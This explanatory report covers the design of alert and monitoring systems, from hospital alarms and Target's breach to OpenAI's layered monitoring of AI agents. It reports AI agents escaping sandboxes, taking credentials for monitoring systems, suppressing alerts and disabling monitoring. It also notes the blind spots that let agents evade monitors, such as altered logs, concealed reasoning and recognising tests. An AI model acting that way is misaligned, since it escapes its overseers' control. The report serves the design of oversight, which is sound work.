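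The Senate staff noted that the alert had a generic name, "malware.binary", and that Target's team might have taken it for a false positive if the software raised such alerts often. Target said at the time that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". Like OpenAI, Target said it was reviewing that judgement with the benefit of hindsight.

A more informative alert might have helped Target, because its staff may not have realised what the program was for. It would have helped OpenAI less on June 27, because the responders there had already investigated and identified the source. In both cases the alert reached people who could have started a response but did not, so the dangerous activity continued.

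FireEye's software could delete suspicious programs automatically, but Target had not enabled that feature. Many security teams leave it off because they don't want software to delete something important by mistake. With the feature off, suspicious programs would stay in place unless a person acted.

Target later put the cost of the theft at about $200 million after insurance. Suppose that deleting a suspicious program by mistake would have caused $10,000 of disruption. If prompt deletion could have prevented the whole loss, it would have been worth doing even if the probability that the program was malicious was one in 20,000. The thieves might have tried again with a different program, so deletion might have prevented less of the loss. If it had prevented only a tenth, the required probability would still have been just one in 2,000.

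### OpenAI's response rules of August 2026

In its technical report, OpenAI says it has expanded chain-of-thought monitoring to cover training and evaluations for its most advanced models. Under the new rules, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment, and OpenAI now expects them to pause it if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

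OpenAI was still building other parts of the system when it published the report. One was software that would terminate an evaluation if nobody answered a page within a short time. Another was a list of severity triggers, which would specify the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the response to each. OpenAI also plans to name the people who may pause or terminate activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

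Under the new rule, responders pause unless they have evidence that continuing is safe. A responder who instead asked whether the alert was true would continue until there was evidence to stop. The word "conclusively" implies a probability threshold, but OpenAI does not give one. If a pause costs $50,000 and the danger would cause a $10 million loss, responders should continue only if they are at least 99.5% sure that there is no danger. For a responder who is 80% sure, the chance of danger is 20%, which is 40 times the 0.5% limit.

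Toyota's car plants have long used a similar default. In *The Toyota Way* (2004), the industrial engineer Jeffrey Liker describes how a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to summon a team leader. The line stops only if the leader has not resolved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the work station. Workers can therefore report a doubt without taking responsibility for stopping the line.

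A strict reading of OpenAI's rule would have led to a pause on June 27, because the agents' coordination was real and nobody could have shown that an alert about it was false. But someone who saw the port sweep as a normal part of a hacking test could still have called the alert false, just as people call it a false alarm when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. The rule would be clearer if it required responders to show that continuing is safe.

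A 30-minute limit would also have helped on July 19, because it would have expired at 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Notification and the decision can still take the company up to 30 minutes each, so an hour can pass before anyone starts stopping the agents.

### What these defaults cost

Pausing by default will stop some harmless experiments. Suppose OpenAI's monitors page responders 100 times a month, and the responders can show within half an hour that 70 of the alerts are harmless. The other 30 lead to pauses that cost $50,000 each, or $1.5 million in total. If one alert in 100 is dangerous and responders never dismiss a dangerous one, the pauses prevent a $10 million loss each month. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, they prevent $1 million in losses a month on average, which is less than they cost.

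Faster checking reduces this cost. If better tools let responders clear 95 of the 100 alerts correctly, there would be five pauses instead of 30, at a cost of $250,000. The rule would then be worthwhile even if only one alert in 1,000 were dangerous.

Automatic termination is more drastic than a pause because it may lose work that a pause would keep. If on-call staff miss 5% of pages, the company in this example would terminate five experiments a month. Pausing automatically and terminating later would lose less work, provided a paused agent can do no further harm. Stopping the agents may not be enough, since programs they have placed on other companies' computers can keep running.

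The default also depends on what the system does. A stopped evaluation harms nobody, so OpenAI can pause when it is unsure. For a hospital ventilator or an aircraft's flight controls, stopping could be the most dangerous option, so the default would have to be switching to a backup or manual control.

Strict defaults give people a reason to avoid triggering them. If only the most severe alerts can stop an experiment, a team with a deadline benefits from having its alerts rated lower. The Washington Metro's "minor" track-circuit alerts show that low ratings can be dangerous. A responder can also avoid a pause by calling an alert false just before the 30 minutes run out.

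OpenAI could limit this pressure by having someone outside the project approve any reduction in an alert's severity, and by recording each one. A sudden fall in severe alerts, with no fall in the total, would suggest that staff were reclassifying them. Reviewers could also check a sample of the alerts that responders dismissed in the last few minutes. Each measure takes time and staff, but less than investigating every alert twice.

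Any on-call responder should be able to pause an experiment, but resuming it should require senior approval, because a mistaken pause costs $50,000 in the example while a mistaken restart could cost $10 million. The senior person must have the evidence from every earlier warning, which OpenAI's leaders lacked in July.

Agents must also have no access to the equipment that stops them. On July 19, agents obtained credentials for part of the monitoring system. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that California's complaint also cites the October incidents in which agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A timer that terminates an evaluation when nobody answers a page does not work if an agent can stop the page from being sent.

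### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

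The articles therefore cover the means and the authority to stop a system, but not how likely harm must be before someone uses them. They also don't include a general default for when the overseer is unsure or absent. Responders with a stop button and full authority to use it might still wait until an alert was more likely true than not.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Even then, they would probably not cover a case like OpenAI's, because the Act exempts most research and testing that companies do before putting a system on the market.

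## Designing alert systems that keep the rare true warning

Requiring responders to pause whenever they are unsure is practical only if few harmless alerts reach them. Designers can reduce that number by deleting, delaying, merging or ranking alerts before a person sees them, but each method can also lose a true warning.

### A defined response for every alert

Industrial plants usually start with alarm rationalisation, in which engineers and operators review every alarm. The standard ISA-18.2 treats an alarm as a message that requires a timely response, so the team records each alarm's cause, what the operator should do, how long they have, and what will happen if they do nothing. If nobody can name a useful response, the team removes the alarm or turns it into a log entry. The team then prioritises the remaining alarms by their consequences and the time available to respond. Plants commonly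 aim to give only about 5% of alarms the highest priority.

On the Washington Metro, this exercise would probably have given circuits that wrongly read "vacant" a higher priority than those that wrongly read "occupied".

Writing down the response to an alert also helps the person who receives it. Nearly 80% of the technical alarms that Drew and colleagues recorded in intensive care were silent text messages about the monitoring equipment. One such message is "Lead I Fail", and few nurses know that it means they should check the electrodes on the right and left arms. Adding that instruction to the message would not create extra alarms.

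Rationalisation protects only against dangers that the team has thought of. Few companies in early 2026 would have had an entry for AI agents leaving each other notes in a software store. Some messages matter only in combination, so a team that considers them one at a time may remove them all. Plants can limit the loss by logging the removed alarms and searching the log after every incident. The work is also slow. Reviewing 5,000 alarms at five minutes each takes the whole team more than 400 hours, and the results go out of date as the plant changes.

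### Delays and deadbands

A delay holds an alert back until the condition has lasted for a set time. If harmless dips in a reading last five seconds on average and their lengths are exponentially distributed, about 5% of them (e^(−15/5)) will outlast a 15-second delay. A real fault that lasts for minutes still raises an alert, 15 seconds late.

Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving Alarm Performance in the Medical Intensive Care Unit Using Delays and Clinical Context*, observed 1,214 alarms over 200 hours. They calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed half of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to no useful action, and that a 19-second delay would have removed two-thirds. Hospitals have made smaller changes. The intensive care unit studied in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* lengthened its alarm delay for low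 blood oxygen from 10 seconds to 15 in 2016, and lowered the limit from 90% to 88%.

Delays also remove correct alarms. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal if it continues. Drew and colleagues calculated that sounding the alarm only for episodes of at least 10 seconds would have removed 85% of the true alarms for it. They recommend offering this setting, because the longer episodes are the ones that would lead staff to treat the patient or record the event. But if a series of short episodes sometimes precedes a long one, the delay hides the series, so the monitor should still count the short ones.

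An alarm for readings that hover around a limit needs a deadband, a gap between the level that starts the alarm and the level that resets it. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* describes a patient for whom staff reduced the lower heart-rate limit from 50 beats a minute to 48. Over the next 2.6 hours the monitor sounded 41 more alarms, many of them for rates just under 48. If an alarm that started below 48 had reset only above 52, many of the 41 would have merged into one. But a further fall, say to 35, could happen during an alarm that has already started, so the monitor needs a separate alarm for the lower level.

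Delaying an alert to see whether a condition persists works for problems such as a high temperature, but not for events that are over in an instant. An AI agent can copy a password in a fraction of a second, and no waiting period would distinguish that from a harmless action.

### Suppression by operating state

Many alarms are meaningful only in some conditions. Low flow through a pump is a problem if the pump is running but normal if an operator has switched it off. Suppression by operating state silences the alarm when the pump is off. Airliners similarly suppress many minor warnings during take-off, when a distraction could do more harm than the fault.

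This method can remove many alarms without affecting true ones, provided that the software has the correct state of the equipment. At the Milford Haven refinery, the control system showed a shut valve as open. Any rule that relied on that reading would have suppressed the wrong alarms.

On August 20, 2008, a Spanair MD-82 crashed on take-off from Madrid, killing 154 people. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. A warning should have sounded when they advanced the throttles, but it didn't. The aircraft's electrical system disables this warning in flight, when retracted flaps are normal. Earlier that day, a sensor heater that should work only in flight had been running on the ground, and technicians disconnected it. One relay controlled both the heater and the warning. Spain's accident investigation commission could not establish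 why the warning failed, but a faulty relay would explain both symptoms, by putting the heater and the warning in their in-flight settings on the ground.

As the heater example shows, designers can check a suppression rule by comparing the state it assumes with other readings. If the software registers the aircraft as flying while its wheels carry its weight, or a pump as off while it draws power, the system should issue a separate alert about the contradiction.

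People can also create a broader rule than they intended. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told an AI agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to cover the security monitor's notifications and disabled them. Suppression rules are safer if they list the alerts they silence, expire after a set time, and can't be changed by the supervised agent.

### Grouping by cause

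One power failure can stop 50 pumps and trigger an alarm for each. Software that has a map of the equipment's connections can show one message, "power lost to section B", with the other alarms listed beneath it. This method groups different messages that have the same cause, whereas deduplication merges identical messages.

Suppose the 10,000 daily false alerts in the million-action example come from 200 recurring causes. Grouping the alerts into one case per cause would cut the reading time from 500 hours to 10, at three minutes per alert or case. Seeing 50 related alerts in order can also show the reviewer how a fault developed.

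The method fails when a second, unrelated fault occurs during the first. If one of the 50 pumps is on fire, its alarm may be listed under the power failure, where nobody looks for it. Wrong attribution has the same effect. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders correctly traced a port sweep to a hacking evaluation, and this explanation then covered behaviour that the evaluation was not supposed to allow. A group should therefore return to the top of the queue if it gains a new type of alert, or if its alerts continue after the supposed cause has gone.

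### Graded likelihood alerts

Most detectors calculate a score and then discard it, so the reviewer sees either an alert or nothing. A likelihood alert keeps part of the score by showing how likely the danger is, for instance with different colours or words.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no signal" condition. An automated monitor advised them through coloured symbols or synthetic speech. Likelihood information helped participants divide their attention between the tasks, and they used it in their decisions. It did not necessarily add to their mental load.

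Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded likelihood alerts with ordinary two-state alerts in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. Participants with likelihood alerts trusted the system more, complied with more of its alarms and did better on both of their tasks. Letting people check the raw data improved their response to alerts under both systems, but it harmed their other task only when the alerts were two-state. Likelihood alerts combined with access to the raw data gave the best results.

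In the bell-curve model of the million-action example, the monitor could grade an alert "probable" if its score is higher than those of 99.99% of harmless actions.

| Grade | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 6.0 | 100 | 5.7% |
| Possible | 3.5 | 9,900 | 0.035% |

A reviewer could read all the "probable" alerts in about five hours. But more than a third of the true alerts are in the lower grade, where only about one alert in 2,800 is true, and that grade's label encourages people to ignore them. Real signals were far more common in the experiments, so the results are little evidence of how people would treat a grade that is almost always false. The wording of the labels also needs testing. A label such as "probable" would soon lose its meaning on alerts that are true 6% of the time, and a percentage would be more accurate.

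### Alarm counts and patient harm in hospitals

Hospitals have tried many of these methods. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a pilot on a ward for heart patients at Boston Medical Center. Many of the ward's alarms reset themselves, so nurses had learned to wait for them to stop. The hospital changed the default heart-rate limits and reclassified the alarms so that any that still sounded required a nurse to look and act. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000.

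The team reported no harm from missed events, and emergency calls for patients in cardiac arrest fell by half. This is encouraging, but the pilot compared one ward before and after the change, without a control group. Arrests on one ward are also rare. If a ward averages 10 in some period, it will have five or fewer about 7% of the time by chance.

Other hospitals had less success. Nurses in the study of heart-rate alarms adjusted limits for individual patients, but the median rate was 0.46 alarms an hour before the first adjustment and 0.65 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a pilot that introduced new limits and delays, retrained nurses, and disabled alarms that duplicated others or needed no action, such as the tone after every blood-pressure reading. These changes did not cure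 alarm fatigue.

Bonafide and colleagues (2018) ran a stronger test in *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*. They randomly assigned eight units of a children's hospital to continue as usual or to discuss the patients with the most alarms at short daily meetings. Units that held the meetings had only two fewer alarms per patient per day than the others, a difference that could easily have been chance. Patients whom staff discussed had 97 fewer alarms per day than those they did not, but the meetings covered less than one patient per unit per day, too few to change the total. The trial mainly measured alarms, so it does not establish whether the children were safer.

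*Impact of Pulse Oximetry Surveillance on Rescue Events and Intensive Care Unit Transfers* (Taenzer et al., 2010) measured harm to patients after an orthopaedic ward added continuous oxygen monitors deliberately set to sound few alarms. The alarm sounded only when oxygen saturation fell below 80%, after a delay, and the system then paged a nurse. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days, while comparison wards showed no such change. The result shows that a system with few alarms can still protect patients. However, the ward previously had no continuous monitoring of this kind, so the study doesn't show that removing alarms from an existing system makes it safer.

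Paine and colleagues (2016) systematically reviewed 32 studies of monitor alarms, eight of which tested ways to reduce the number of alarms. They concluded that several methods looked promising but needed more rigorous trials that also checked for unintended harm. A change in the number of alarms shows up within days, but trials would have to be large to detect harm such as a missed cardiac arrest, which may happen once in several years on a given ward.

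### Staged screening

Deleting or ranking alerts uses information the detector already has, while staged screening collects more. A fast monitor checks everything, and slower, more careful filters examine only what it flags.

In the million-action example, the monitor passes on about 9.5 true alerts and 10,000 false ones a day. Suppose the company adds a reviewing program that has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.02 and reads the context of each alert. An investigating program, with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, then gathers more evidence on the remaining alerts.

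| After this stage | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.095% | 0.95 |
| Reviewing program | 8.6 | 200 | 4.1% | 0.86 |
| Investigating program | 7.7 | 10 | 43% | 0.77 |

People now receive about 18 alerts a day, which take less than an hour at three minutes each. Raising the monitor's threshold enough to cut false alerts to 10 a day would have reduced the hit rate to 0.38, half of what the three stages achieve, because a higher threshold adds no evidence.

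The filters discard true alerts about another 1.8 harmful actions a day. Reviewers would still stop more harmful actions with the filters if the share of true alerts they recognised among 10,000 alerts were less than 81% (0.77 / 0.95) of the share they recognised among 18. In visual searches by Wolfe and colleagues, people found 93% of targets when half of the images contained one and 70% when one in a hundred did. At those rates, reviewers would stop 7.2 harmful actions a day with the filters and 6.7 without them. Real reviewers would probably recognise less than 70% of the true alerts in the longer queue, where fewer than one in a hundred alerts are true.

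A full-time reviewer could also read far more than 18 alerts a day. A company that has one should loosen its filters until they pass perhaps 100, which would recover some of the discarded warnings.

### What shared blind spots do

Multiplying the rates assumes that each filter is as accurate on events the previous stage passed as on events in general. This assumption is least plausible for false alerts. A harmless security test that resembles an attack may trigger the other programs as well as the monitor. If their false alarm rates on such cases are ten times higher, at 0.20 and 0.50, people receive 1,000 false alerts a day. Precision is then below 1%, and reading each day's alerts takes 50 hours.

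If all the programs miss the same harmful actions, the overall hit rate is higher than 0.77, because each later stage discards fewer of the true alerts that reach it. With complete overlap it would be 0.90. But any kind of harmful action that the programs cannot recognise would then get through every time, and adding another filter of the same design would not catch an agent that learns to produce that kind.

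In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, an academic at Monash University, lists four things that current monitoring tends to miss: slow attempts that never look dramatic, coordination visible only across several agents, changes to an agent's own logs, and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. Three programs that each read one agent's transcript would share all or most of these weaknesses. The company would gain more from a filter that reads different evidence, such as network records, or that looks at all the company's agents together.

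### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 29, 2026) describes the expanded system as four layers of monitoring followed by a human response. The aim is to use little computing power on most activity and more on cases that look suspicious.

The first layer, Layer 0, consists of activation probes, small programs that check the numbers inside a model for worrying patterns as it works. Because they don't generate or read text, they can monitor a large amount of activity with little compute. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result.

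In Layer 1, a language model checks the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. If it finds something, an investigating agent takes over in Layer 2. This agent can read the full history, look up an evaluation's purpose, and run code in an isolated environment to test an explanation. One version looks for security incidents that may need intervention, and another for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate risk.

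For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, including network logs and earlier incidents. A security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

Layer 3 is the best protection against shared blind spots, because an agent that writes a misleading account of its actions still leaves network traffic. Layers 1 and 2 both rely heavily on what the agent writes. OpenAI says advanced models have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. Models may also learn to hide misconduct if training penalises them whenever a monitor detects it. OpenAI therefore leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a sample sets off the monitors, and keeps the sample in training. This protects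 the monitor's hit rate, but the misconduct may continue to earn a reward.

Two kinds of activity skip the probes and go directly to Layer 1: reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models, in which a model learns from rewards, and OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", without explaining further. This way, a miss by the probes can't prevent a review. The reviewing model checks this activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work, and OpenAI plans to add checks at least every 30 minutes.

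Even with four detection layers, false alerts limit which warnings reach people and when. According to OpenAI, only alerts from training the most advanced models can page a responder at any hour. Alerts from most other work arrive only during working hours, and the company has switched off paging for internal Codex use. However well the detection layers work, an alert raised on a Sunday that waits until Monday has low fidelity if the harm takes an hour.

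OpenAI has not published hit rates or false alarm rates for any layer of its monitoring system, so nobody outside the company can repeat the staged-screening calculation for it. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood on July 21, before much of the expansion, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

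Other companies have adopted similar designs. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026) describes papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes screen first and a language model examines what they flag. Both systems look for misuse by customers rather than misconduct by the model. The difference matters because a model in training might learn to avoid a probe, while a customer cannot directly alter the model's internal activity.

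### Random checks of unflagged activity

In a staged system, the later filters cannot reveal what the first filter missed, because those cases never reach them. OpenAI therefore sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. The company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, and a random sample can include kinds that no one predicted.

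In the million-action example, the monitor misses one harmful action every two days. A 5% sample contains 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 of these a day, or one every 40 days, which is far too few to rely on for protection. The sample is mainly useful for estimating how many harmful actions the monitor misses.

If the company found nine missed actions in a year of sampling, it could estimate the total by dividing by the sampling rate, 0.05, which gives 180. Allowing for chance, the true number is probably between about 80 and 340. The monitor's hit rate would then be between 91% and 98%, a useful result because most organisations cannot measure this rate at all. The estimate assumes that whoever checks the sample recognises harmful actions. If the checking program misses the same kinds of action as the monitor, the estimate of missed actions will be too low and nothing will reveal the error.

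The sample also creates work because it contains about 49,500 harmless actions a day. At the false alarm rates assumed for the later filters, about 50 of these would reach people as alerts, five times the number of false alerts from the monitor's own output. The company could avoid this by checking the sample on a separate schedule, or by requiring stronger evidence before paging anyone about a sampled case.

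A smaller sample catches proportionally fewer harmful actions. *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (Diario TI, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed part of its internal activity only through a 0.2% sample, and that its agents' unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests fell within that part. In the million-action example, a 0.2% sample would include a missed harmful action about once in 1,000 days. Sampling works better against persistent misconduct. If an agent takes 100 harmful actions and the company samples each independently, a 5% sample has a 99% chance of including at least one, compared with 18% for a 0.2% sample. A company can identify high-risk work such as a hacking test in advance, so it should review all of it.

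### A replay and a live detection

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the behaviour it had recorded during the July intrusion. In the replay, the system alerted the security team roughly half an hour after the sandbox escape, more than 30 hours before the point at which the real break-in at Hugging Face occurred. OpenAI believes its responders could have intervened well before the models reached outside services, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

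The replay is a reasonable first test, since a system that failed it would be of little use. But OpenAI built the expansion in response to this incident and knew what the recording contained. The company also ran the test itself and has published no independent validation. A replay does not measure how many false alerts the same settings produce on ordinary days, and it cannot show what people would have done with the alert. On June 27, responders had received an alert about similar behaviour and let the evaluation continue.

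A live case in September is better evidence, because it involved people and nobody had chosen the event. During a training run, a model found a way onto the internet through DNS, which translates website names into network addresses. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that the team could investigate during the run. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. On July 19, responders had taken more than five hours to begin stopping the evaluations.

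This account also comes from OpenAI, and it is one success out of an unknown number of attempts. A system with a hit rate of only 0.3 would also produce successes like this. Nobody can estimate how often the monitors work unless the company reports the escapes it found by other means, such as its random sample or an outside complaint.

### Planted test cases for reviewers

The people who receive alerts also need testing, and true alerts are too rare to test them. Airports solve this with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the software then shows whether the picture was a test. Supervisors learn how many of the inserted threats each screener finds, and screeners see more weapons than they would in passengers' bags alone.

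Laboratory research supports the second benefit, within limits. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but brief retraining periods with many targets and full feedback helped. When targets became rare again, people remained more willing to report them.

A company could test how well its reviewers catch real warnings about AI agents by planting realistic test cases among their ordinary alerts. Suppose it plants 100 a month and the reviewers catch 80. Their true catch rate is then probably between 71% and 87%. At three minutes each, the test cases would take five hours a month to read. Anthropic used this approach in a study of its coding agent, replacing a permission request with a dangerous command.

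If planted cases all come from one template, reviewers learn to recognise the template. Worse, reviewers who have seen many tests may assume that a real warning is another test. They should therefore respond to each case as if it were real. The software should reveal a test only after they respond, but before their response stops any real work.

Tests of the monitors have a similar weakness. OpenAI warns that models are getting better at detecting when a situation is artificial, and may behave differently when they do. A model that recognises a staged opportunity to misbehave could decline it, and the company wouldn't learn how the model behaves in real use or whether the monitors would detect misconduct. Testing the monitors on recorded incidents avoids this problem but covers only misconduct that someone has already found.

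### Measures to track

No single number describes alert fidelity, and the easiest ones to collect are the easiest to improve by accident or design.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Count the alerts that prove true, separately for each type | A higher threshold improves it by missing more |
| Time to acknowledgement | Measure from the dangerous event, and report the slowest cases as well as the average | People can acknowledge alerts without reading them |
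| Estimated misses | Check a random sample of unflagged activity and plant known cases | The checker may have the same blind spot as the monitor |
| End-to-end test success | Count the artificial events that lead a person to take the right action in time | Recipients may recognise the test or expect it at a fixed hour |

These measures should be reported side by side. When the company in the example adds its two filters, precision rises from 0.095% to 43%, and a manager who tracked only precision would see a more than 400-fold improvement. But the software's estimated misses also rise, from 0.5 to 2.3 a day, which looks like a serious decline. The company can settle which change matters more with an end-to-end test, running the same planted actions through the alert path with and without the filters and counting how many a person stops. A path that carries fewer alerts is harder to tell from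 a broken one, so the company should add a heartbeat before it adds the filters.
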